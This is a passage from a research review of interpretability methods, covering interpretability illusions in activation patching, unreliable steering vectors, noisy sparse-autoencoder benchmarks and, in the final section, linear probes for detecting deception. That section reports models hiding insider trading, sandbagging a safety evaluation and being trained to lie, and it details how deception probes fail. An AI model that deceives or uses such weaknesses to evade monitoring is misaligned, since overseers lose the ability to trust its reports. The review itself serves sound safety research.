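2. Their components along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by 4/√2.
3. Adding 4/√2 times v to the second activation adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch makes the network behave as if its input were 5 by taking the difference between the inputs from the disconnected first number and using it to switch on the dormant second one. The network never does this by itself, so v only appears to carry the signal.

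The MLPs in real models have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the name task to look for a direction that carries the order of the two names. They tried one MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to play no significant part, and the residual stream just after it. For each learned direction, they also tested what remained after removing the disconnected part. (In the residual stream, this was the part that three important attention heads cannot read.)

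| What they patched | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

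The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of it. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the first is an illusion and the second is real. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is the kind of null-model test that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.

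Researchers have found that changing an MLP's weights can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when the MLP is in a layer that doesn't seem to store the tower's location. This edit may also work by switching on a dormant pathway. If so, its success doesn't show where the model stores the original fact.

### The reply

The developers of DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the test to h₃, the number that carries the signal in the copying network. Part of that direction is disconnected too, because changing h₂ by −1 and h₃ by 2 leaves the output the same. After they removed this part, the patch moved the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly rejected h₃.

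This result depends on Wu and colleagues' choice to leave the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. If that part is rescaled to length 1, as in an ordinary patch, it moves the output all the way to 5. The same is true of the illusory direction, so the test cannot separate the two in this network with or without rescaling. A real MLP has hundreds of output dimensions instead of one, which gives the test more information to use.

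Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they count as finding nothing. They point out that a model's preference for a name can halve, with the probability falling from 0.505 to 0.5025, without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that a 47% drop is large for one component, because several components usually contribute to an answer and three such drops together would change it.

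Another objection is that, in the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may do nothing more general than make the model return the other prompt's answer. This objection doesn't apply to the name task, where they tested with new names and sentence templates.

Researchers still disagree about whether a direction like the one in the MLP is part of the model's mechanism. The MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and a patch along one direction would separate them. Makelov and colleagues admit they can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely because almost every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. Wu and colleagues see the directions as facts about the network's geometry, which a good method should find. Méloux and colleagues,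 in their work on small networks, think that the two sides want different things from an explanation. The direction is useful for predicting and controlling the output, even if the model never uses it on its own.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

The table above contains another oddity. The learned direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, 140.7% compared with 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz investigated why this happens. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, and let w be the gradient of the output. For small changes, patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

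(d·w)(d·Δ)

and patching everything has the effect w·Δ. If d₁, d₂ and so on are at right angles and together span the space, their effects add up to that of the whole. One of them can therefore exceed the whole only if the others add up to a negative number.

With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), for example, patching everything has an effect of 1. Patching only the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching only the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.207. What changed lies entirely along Δ, so the halfway direction is not a better match for it, but DAS will still select that direction if training rewards a larger effect.

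Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models, starting with the last activation before the output. Patching that entire activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. With the usual training objective, DAS exceeded this natural effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 3, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, so that training aimed for the natural effect instead of the largest one, the excess mostly disappeared and the result was typically within 3% of the natural effect.

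They also tested 18,221 places inside six small models. At 16,489 of them, DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small.

They advise researchers to patch the whole activation first and report its effect alongside that of the learned direction. If patching the whole activation has no effect, a learned direction's success is not evidence that the model uses that location. This check would catch the MLP direction, but it would miss the illusory direction in the copying network, because patching that direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole activation. The check measures the size of an effect, so it cannot show that a direction represents the intended concept.

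### Steering

Steering changes an activation from h to h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. In one common method, contrastive activation addition, v is the difference between average activations on examples with and without some behavior. If adding v makes the model more agreeable, for instance, a researcher may conclude that v represents agreeableness.

The average effect can hide large differences between prompts. If a vector meant to raise a score raises it by 3 points on seven prompts but lowers it by 2 on the other three, the average is still a gain of 1.5. Tan and colleagues found such reversals in 2024 when they tested steering vectors on chat versions of Llama 2 and Qwen. The 2026 thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that the effects in their tests varied greatly between inputs, and that a significant portion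 of inputs moved in the wrong direction. This happened partly because the models were biased toward particular answers, such as "A" over "B", even though the training data were balanced.

Behaviors that were hard to steer in one model were usually hard to steer in the other, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from the behavior or the test data than from the model. The vectors also had less effect when Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. The vectors carried over best to new prompts when the model already tended to behave in the intended way, so steering is least dependable where a developer would most want to change the model. In 2026, the thesis still treats this unreliability as a problem to explain.

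### What an intervention adds

A successful patch with a natural activation is strong evidence that the model uses something at the patched location, at least on the tested inputs. A failed patch is weaker evidence that it doesn't. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when an ablation disables one component, others that are normally inactive can take over, so a part the model relies on may seem unimportant.

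A successful intervention also doesn't establish what the patched direction represents. Suppose an auditor has a probe for deception, patches the activation along the probe's direction from an honest conversation into a deceptive one, and sees the model start telling the truth. The direction might represent deception, but if the deceptive prompts all asked the model to play a character, it might represent role-play instead. The auditor would need to test cases where the two explanations predict different results, such as a character who tells the truth or a lie told without role-play, because repeating the patch on more prompts of the same kind would not distinguish them.

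## Can the scores that grade these tools be trusted?

Only some of these scores can be trusted, and mostly for telling apart autoencoders that differ a lot. Researchers have to rely on indirect scores because they have no list of a model's true features. They usually accept new designs because of small gains on these scores, so noise can make a useless change look like an improvement or hide a real one.

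### The standard tests

Most comparisons use *SAEBench*, which ran its eight tests on more than 200 autoencoders. It doesn't combine the results into one number, because the tests use different scales and researchers care about different properties. The table describes five of the original tests and sae-probes, which was added later.

| Test | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Sparse probing | How well the few latents that best track a concept, such as a text's language, classify new examples (5 datasets) |
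| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets and more careful fitting of the classifier |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How far masking the latents for gender corrects a probe that learned to confuse gender with profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether masking the latents for one profession harms the probe for that profession more than the probes for others |
| Autointerpretability | How well a language model's description of a latent predicts where it fires |
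| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one fact about a city, such as its country, and leaves other facts alone |

SCR and TPP depend on how many latents the tester masks, so "TPP top-50" means TPP with 50 latents masked.

### Running the same test twice

SAEBench's developers wanted every test to be reproducible. Chanin (2026), who helped develop SAEBench, checked this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by running each test five times on one public autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the test's random seed. Any difference between each test's five scores is therefore noise.

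| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | As a share of the average | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, changing the intended fact | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
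| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

Three other autoencoders, for Gemma, GPT-2 and Llama, showed broadly the same pattern, though TPP top-50 was steadier on GPT-2 and Llama.

RAVEL's combined score varies much less than the two scores it averages. The scores for changing the intended fact and for leaving other facts alone had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If the two varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. It was 0.001, so when one score rose, the other must have fallen by almost the same amount.

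The last column of the table comes from a short calculation. Suppose a researcher tests two autoencoders once each, and each score has a standard deviation of s. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of s√2. If s were known exactly, a difference would have to exceed 1.96 of these standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level. Chanin estimated s from only five runs, which raises the cutoff to 2.776, so the smallest reliable difference is

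2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

For TPP top-50, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.021, or about 0.083, which is nearly as large as the average score. For TPP top-10, the threshold of about 0.039 is larger than the average score of 0.025, so a single run could not reliably distinguish this autoencoder from one that scored zero.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With n runs of each autoencoder, the threshold is t × s × √(2/n), where t is the cutoff for 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. That gives 2.27 × s for three runs and 1.46 × s for five. Chanin's paper gives roughly 1.6 × s and 1.0 × s, which are lower than its own formula implies. With five runs, the threshold for TPP top-50 would still be about 0.03.

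These thresholds help readers judge published results. By Chanin's figures for a GPT-2 autoencoder, the threshold for autointerpretability is about 0.012, so the gain of 0.032 that Gerasimov and colleagues got from recurring latents is probably more than test noise. But the thresholds are only a rough guide, because the noise differed by up to a factor of two between autoencoders. They also leave out the variation from retraining an autoencoder.

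### Scores that fall during training

A good measure of quality should generally rise as an autoencoder trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, autointerpretability, both kinds of sparse probing and RAVEL's combined score improved. TPP improved in all four autoencoders when the test masked ten latents or fewer, and declined in all four when it masked 50 or more. SCR top-10, the standard setting, declined in both BatchTopK autoencoders, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

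A falling score alone does not prove that a test is faulty. The test might be correctly detecting that training has made an autoencoder worse at isolating concepts, for example through absorption. Synthetic data can help distinguish these cases because the autoencoder's quality on such data is known.

Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five types on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. Each autoencoder had 4,096 latents. Chanin measured its quality by matching its latents one to one with true features and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. Chanin then ranked the autoencoders by quality and by each test, and compared the quality ranking with each test's ranking using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

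| Test | 10 latents masked | 100 masked | 500 masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |

With 500 latents masked, SCR tended to give better autoencoders lower scores. Even at its standard setting, it ranked a perfect autoencoder, built by hand from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP looks more reliable with more latents masked, but its correlation with quality was just as high (+0.71) when the test used rare features that the autoencoders were too small to cover. TPP may therefore reflect how latents mix features.

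Sparse probing did better, with correlations of +0.48 to +0.87 on concepts that the autoencoders at least partly covered. But with 16 latents, its scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish the autoencoders well. Almost every autoencoder identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although their quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check autointerpretability or RAVEL this way, because both need real language.

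The results also depend on the synthetic data. Across three variants of the data with different feature frequencies or strengths, the correlation between SCR top-10 and quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, though each correlation was calculated from only five trained autoencoders.

### Telling similar autoencoders apart

Researchers usually compare small changes to one design. To imitate this, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed only in the number of nested dictionaries sampled at each training step. Chanin trained each version with three seeds, for 12 runs in total, then split the variation in each score into the parts due to the version, the seed and fluctuations during a run.

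In simulations with pure noise, the version appeared to account for more than 20% of the variation less than once in a thousand runs. On the real autoencoders, it accounted for more than 20% for only 7 of the 34 scores. Four of these were basic statistics, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score, and the version accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in each. For sparse probing with one latent, the version accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%.

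Different versions also scored best on different tests. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.44 for the very different autoencoders in the training experiment and 0.08 for the four similar ones. The second figure may be lower partly because the four versions are about equally good, in which case a failure to separate them isn't a flaw in the test. A researcher who ran the tests once would still see a winner, and on several tests, including SCR top-10, that winner changed with every training seed.

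Chanin concludes that sae-probes is the most reliable of the tests and that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP. This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka autoencoders, which did best on five of the eight tests in the original SAEBench results: SCR, TPP, absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL. The developers also named SCR as a test that clearly separated the designs.

Some of the most reliable tests do not check the direction in which a latent points. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained autoencoder, so that each latent still fired at the right time but pointed the wrong way. Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerpretability scores changed by no more than 0.001, because these tests use only the encoder. RAVEL's combined score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero. RAVEL is therefore the only steady test of the six that checks the directions,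 which matter to anyone who wants to steer a model with a latent. However, SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only for Gemma models.

Reconstruction error distinguishes between autoencoders better than any of these tests. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed with their hand-built autoencoder that faulty latents can have lower reconstruction error than correct ones.

### How a latent gets its score

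Autointerpretability looks precise in Chanin's table because it averages over many latents. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure in SAEBench, which repeats these steps for 1,000 latents:

1. A language model reads 15 passages of 21 tokens each, with the tokens on which the latent fires in brackets, and writes a short description.
2. A judge, also a language model, gets the description and 14 other passages in random order. Four come from text on which the latent fires, and ten are random.
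3. The judge predicts which of the 14 passages make the latent fire, and the share of correct answers is the latent's score.

One changed answer moves a latent's score by 1/14, or 0.07. Errors of about 0.13 per latent would shrink to 0.004 in the average over 1,000 latents (0.13/√1000), which is the standard deviation Chanin found. So the average can be steady even if the scores of individual latents are not.

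The baseline for these scores is also higher than it seems. If a latent doesn't activate on any of the ten random passages, a judge that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time. Chanin's control with a random encoder scored 0.694, so a score of 0.84 is less impressive than it would be if the baseline were 0.5.

### Changing one step at a time

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied the scores of single latents. They used autoencoders for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, and aimed for about 250 latents in each experiment. For each latent they calculated four scores:

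- Simulation is the correlation between the strengths that the judge predicts from the description and the latent's real strengths.
- Detection measures how well the judge separates texts on which the latent fires from random ones.
- Fuzzing shows the judge texts with some tokens marked and measures how well it recognizes correct markings.
- Purity measures whether the latent fires more strongly on texts that, according to the judge, express the described concept.

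They then changed one part of the procedure at a time. They took the texts from four different collections, drew five sets of ten examples from each latent's 100 strongest, had two different models write the descriptions, and reworded each description three times. Gemini Flash was the judge throughout.

To measure agreement, they used the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

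Suppose latent A scores 0.8 and latent B scores 0.4, and both get the same scores on a second draw. All the variance is between the latents, so the ICC is 1. If the second draw instead gives A 0.4 and B 0.8, both latents average 0.6, so all the variance is within the latents and the ICC shows no agreement. The average over both latents is still 0.6 on each draw, so a paper that reported only that average would not reveal the disagreement.

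The researchers treat an ICC of at least 0.75 as good and one below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall below zero because the calculation subtracts the differences that noise alone would produce.

| What changed (Pythia / Apertus) | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
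| Model that writes the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description hardly affected simulation and detection scores, as one would hope, but changed fuzzing scores a great deal. Simulation scores from different random draws showed almost no agreement. One latent in Pythia got nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, on all five draws. Comparing the descriptions would not have revealed that its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Its detection score was 0.650 every time.

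Some of this instability may come from the experiment itself. The simulation score, averaged over all latents in Pythia, ranged from −0.124 on one draw to 0.522 on another. If the draws were independent for each latent, averaging over more than 200 latents should nearly cancel out the differences between them. The five draws also ranked in the same order on Apertus, where scores ranged from −0.128 to 0.459. This suggests that something affected every latent in a draw. Such a shared shift counts as disagreement in the ICC for random draws.

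A shift shared by all latents can't change their ranking, but the rankings were unstable too. The ten latents with the highest simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random lists would (0.82 times the chance level for Pythia and 0.97 for Apertus). With about 240 latents, two random lists of ten share fewer than one latent on average. After rewording, by contrast, the top-ten lists for Pythia typically shared about seven latents on simulation and nine on detection.

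This instability was hardest to see in the average scores for detection. On Apertus, the average detection score stayed between 0.599 and 0.604 across the five draws, but the top-ten lists again overlapped no more than expected by chance. With ten positive and ten negative texts, detection scores also move in steps of 0.05, which makes it hard to rank latents whose scores mostly lie near 0.6. An average over many latents can still be useful, but a researcher who picks the ten "most interpretable" latents for closer study may be picking them largely at random.

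### When a different score is correct

Van der Ben and colleagues point out that the effect of changing the text collection is harder to interpret, because a latent may really behave differently on different text. One latent in Pythia was described in terms of bacteria and disease on ordinary text and computer viruses on program code. Both descriptions could be right if the latent responds to infection in general. A latent that specializes in one kind of text should also score differently on other kinds.

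The researchers doubt that specialization explains all of the disagreement, because agreement was also poor between two general collections, the Pile and C4. This is reasonable evidence of noise, but the Pile also contains code and scientific papers, so the two collections are not interchangeable.

They conclude that the procedure affects scores more than the type of autoencoder does. The type accounted for 3% or less of the variance in seven of eight cases and 15% in the eighth. The exact shares depend on how drastically they varied each step, and including program code probably increased the share for text collections. The finding matters most for comparisons between papers, because within one paper researchers can use the same texts and models for every autoencoder, which cancels out much of the effect.

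### Scoring well without the description

A judge could also get a good score by counting the marked tokens instead of using the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. In tests for 500 GPT-2 latents, the correct examples had an average of 1.9 marked tokens and the incorrect ones had 3.6, because the software chose the number of marks differently for the two groups.

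A rule that only counted marks was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over correct and incorrect examples, when it was given the number of marks in the incorrect ones. The language-model judges, which read the descriptions, scored 83.8%. Another version of the rule inferred that number from the unlabeled examples. It beat the judges by 90.2% to 84.4% on 500 new latents, but it was unclear whether it did better than them on a small set of Gemma tests.

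The judges may not have used this clue. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that the marks no longer provided it, the accuracy of one judge, Llama 3.1 70B, changed by only 0.001. Chen therefore does not claim that published rankings are wrong. But the result means that a high fuzzing score alone is weak evidence that a description is good.

Swapping in the wrong descriptions is a better check. In simulation tests on newly cut passages, a commercial model called Jev averaged a correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, so its score depended on the content of the descriptions.

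### When the judge changes

Autointerpretability scores can also go out of date, because companies replace the language models that write and grade the descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which graded some of Neuronpedia's stored tests, is no longer available, so Chen had to use Gemma 3 27B. Removing the clue from the marks raised Gemma's accuracy by 0.028 but had made no difference to Llama's, so a check on one judge may not hold for its replacement.

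Several of Chen's other results show how much the choice of models can matter:

- OpenAI published simulation scores for GPT-2 XL neurons in 2023, with GPT-4 as the judge. On 400 of these neurons, GPT-4's average was 0.160. Jev scored 0.197 with the same neurons, descriptions and texts.
- Descriptions by GPT-4o mini scored 0.098 higher than descriptions by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on stored passages. On new passages the gap was 0.062, which could be due to chance.
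- Llama 3.1 70B had an average accuracy of 0.812 in the stored tests. When Chen ran the same model locally on the original examples, it scored 0.861.

The gap of 0.049 between the two Llama results is larger than the published fuzzing gap of 0.03 between two Gemma Scope autoencoders, one with 131,000 latents and the other with 16,000. If one paper graded its autoencoder in 2024 and another in 2026, a difference of a few hundredths between their scores could come entirely from the models and the way the researchers ran them. To compare the two autoencoders, someone would have to grade both again with the same models.

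Scores do not always drift. Chanin reran SAEBench on a public Gemma Scope autoencoder and got an autointerpretability score of 0.820, close to the published 0.828. No company can withdraw a judge with openly available weights, but the Llama result suggests that researchers also need to record how they ran the judge.

### What to report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum list for any paper that uses autointerpretability scores.

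| Item | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| Text collection | Name, size and kind of text |
| Sampling | Number of examples per latent and how the researchers chose them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | Name and version of the model that wrote the descriptions |
| Stability | ICC, overlap between top lists, or both |

They also propose repeating the scoring with several random draws to check that the results are stable before reaching conclusions. An ICC below 0.5, or top lists that overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance, is a warning. The overlap requirement is lenient, since with 240 latents, two top-ten lists would pass if they shared a single latent.

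Chanin recommends that researchers report reconstruction, sae-probes, sparse probing, RAVEL's combined score and autointerpretability by default, and avoid SCR, TPP and the separate parts of RAVEL. For small differences, they should average several runs and compare the result with the smallest reliable difference. Chen adds that they should report each autointerpretability score next to the best score a rule can get without reading the description. This baseline serves the same purpose as the partly frozen autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues.

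The minimum list includes the model that wrote the descriptions but omits the judge, which van der Ben and colleagues kept the same in all their experiments. This gap is important, and Chen's results suggest adding the judge's name, version and settings.

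## What does a probe measure when it scores well?

A probe can score well by detecting the intended property or something that tends to accompany it. The difference matters a lot for probes meant to detect deception, because developers have few examples of the cases that worry them most.

### A near-perfect deception probe

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe that separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, on kinds of deception absent from its training data. In some tests the model concealed insider trading, and in others it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how the training works:

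1. Take a simple statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Insert it as the model's response twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
3. Save the activations for every token of the response except the last five, so that the probe can't learn from whether the sentence turns out to be true.
4. Train the probe to predict which instruction the model received.

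The response is the same in both cases, so the probe can distinguish them only by the effect of the instruction. But the training label then records what the model was told to do. The model never chooses to lie during training, because the researchers supply its words.

Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe sometimes flags completely honest responses and often flags fiction. They also built a probe for Gemma 2 9B using the same recipe and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. On the part about facts the model knows, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, below chance.

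Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code set the threshold so that 1% of individual tokens exceeded it, when the method called for 1% of responses. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive responses caught in role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs.

### Two labels that always agree

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that a probe's training labels can cause it to score below chance, so a model that gets such a score has not necessarily hidden the truth or stopped representing it. In Jayabahu's experiments, a model plays a simple game in which the system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite.

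| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a "truth probe" only on ally trials. The true bit and the prescribed answer are identical on all of them, so training on either label produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing the probe on new ally trials can't reveal which label it follows, and neither can a control task, which checks for memorization.

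Rival trials can reveal it. The AUROC compares pairs of trials, here one where the bit is 1 and one where it is 0. Switching to the prescribed answer reverses both labels in every pair, so each correct ranking becomes wrong and each wrong one becomes correct. Ties count as half either way. Therefore

AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

A probe that scores 0.006 for the truth scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer. It ranks the rival trials almost perfectly, but in reverse.

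Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game until it gave a false answer on every rival trial in the evaluation. Each prompt assigned random letters to 0 and 1, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting which letter the model was about to write. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, across three training runs. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations.

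The second kind of probe can't be relying on the prescribed answer alone. To recover the true bit from that answer, a probe would have to keep it for allies and reverse it for rivals, which no linear probe can do using only the answer and the user's role. The activations must therefore contain other information about the bit.

Aliased labels don't always lead to reversed scores. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes trained on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 against the truth on rival trials. Aliased labels don't determine what a probe will follow, which varies between models.

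Jayabahu notes that the probes trained on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples, compared with about 350 for the others, so the extra data may account for some of the improvement. Jayabahu also notes that these probes needed labeled examples of the model deceiving someone, which a developer may not have.

The most important limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may just be finding a copy of it. To check this, Jayabahu made a version where the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma, the probe could find a stated bit by layer 4, but in this version it stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models lied reliably in this version, so the check did not reproduce the main result.

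Jayabahu's experiments show that a below-chance score alone is poor evidence that a model no longer represents which statements are true. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains the failures other researchers have reported.

Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions face a similar ambiguity. If the two instructions are equally common, and following the deceptive one means lying, then the label "told to deceive" agrees with the label "lied" at the rate

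½ [(1 − lie rate under the honest instruction) + lie rate under the deceptive instruction]

With lie rates of 0% and 90%, the labels agree on 95% of examples. Jayabahu also inserted responses that gave no value for the bit and so couldn't be lies about it. Probes could still identify which instruction the model had received, so doing that successfully doesn't establish that a probe detects lies.

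### Refitting the probe for each prompt

Researchers who compare several prompts often train a new probe for each. If the scores differ, the cause could be a difference in the model's activations or in the probes. Jayabahu tested this with 15 versions of the game's system prompt, using Llama 3.1 8B with the same weights throughout. Jayabahu trained a probe on ally trials from one version and applied it to the other 14 without retraining it. For comparison, Jayabahu trained a new probe on each version's own ally trials.

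The refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while the frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On the prompt version with the largest gap, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same set of rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. A researcher who saw only the 0.080 might conclude that this prompt had made the model hide the truth, although the frozen probe could find it in the same activations.

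Two versions of the prompt led the model to deceive rivals at almost the same rate, about 80%, but the probes refitted for each version scored 0.998 and 0.080. The model's behavior therefore doesn't explain the difference in scores.

A frozen probe can mislead too. When Jayabahu took a probe trained on stated bits and applied it to the version where the model works out the bit, its AUROC fell to 0.282 in one Gemma model. Refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both kinds. (Changes to the model itself raise a separate problem for frozen probes.)

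### One probe or several?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens to see which of these mattered. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B. On Gemma, the layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%.

One study found that the choice of instructions explained most of the variance in its probes' scores, and concluded that the probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the subject. But the same result would appear if each probe instead detected some peculiarity of its own instructions.

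They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe (Natarajan and colleagues) | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The largest gain was on the MASK facts, where instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. However, the 0.797 average uses the best probe for each dataset, which the researchers chose after testing all 16 on it. Choosing the best of 16 would give some gain even if the differences between them were random.

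Two further tests suggest that part of the gain is real. When the researchers picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. They also created 16 datasets, each with a known type of deception. The matching probe beat the original in 12 of them but was among the top three in only 8, so a developer who knows what to look for can often find a better probe than a general one.

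More variety in the training data does not seem to be enough. Cooney and colleagues trained a probe on the more varied instructions and tested it on 31 models with many kinds of lies. Its median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original probe. This didn't test matching, because one probe had to cover every kind of lie.

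### What else could the probe be detecting?

Even a perfect score on new subjects can come from a shortcut. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography, and it scored 1.000 on science and history. But every lie followed a prompt that proposed a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize the prompt template.

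Natarajan and colleagues told a model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The original probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions about outright lies did not. The original probe may have responded to the conflict between the answer and the model's assigned role.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested such alternatives directly. They had models play characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, and collected true answers from the same models acting as ordinary assistants. In this dataset, the system prompt alone reveals which answers are false. The researchers therefore ran a second test, with both answers placed after the same character's prompt.

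They also built three datasets in which truth conflicts with a property that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give one.
- **Character's belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false.
- **Compliance:** the right answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong one follows it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the model answers "(13)" or "[11]".

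The table shows the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B. The first row is the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and the last row is a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues.

| Training data | Original prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
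| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
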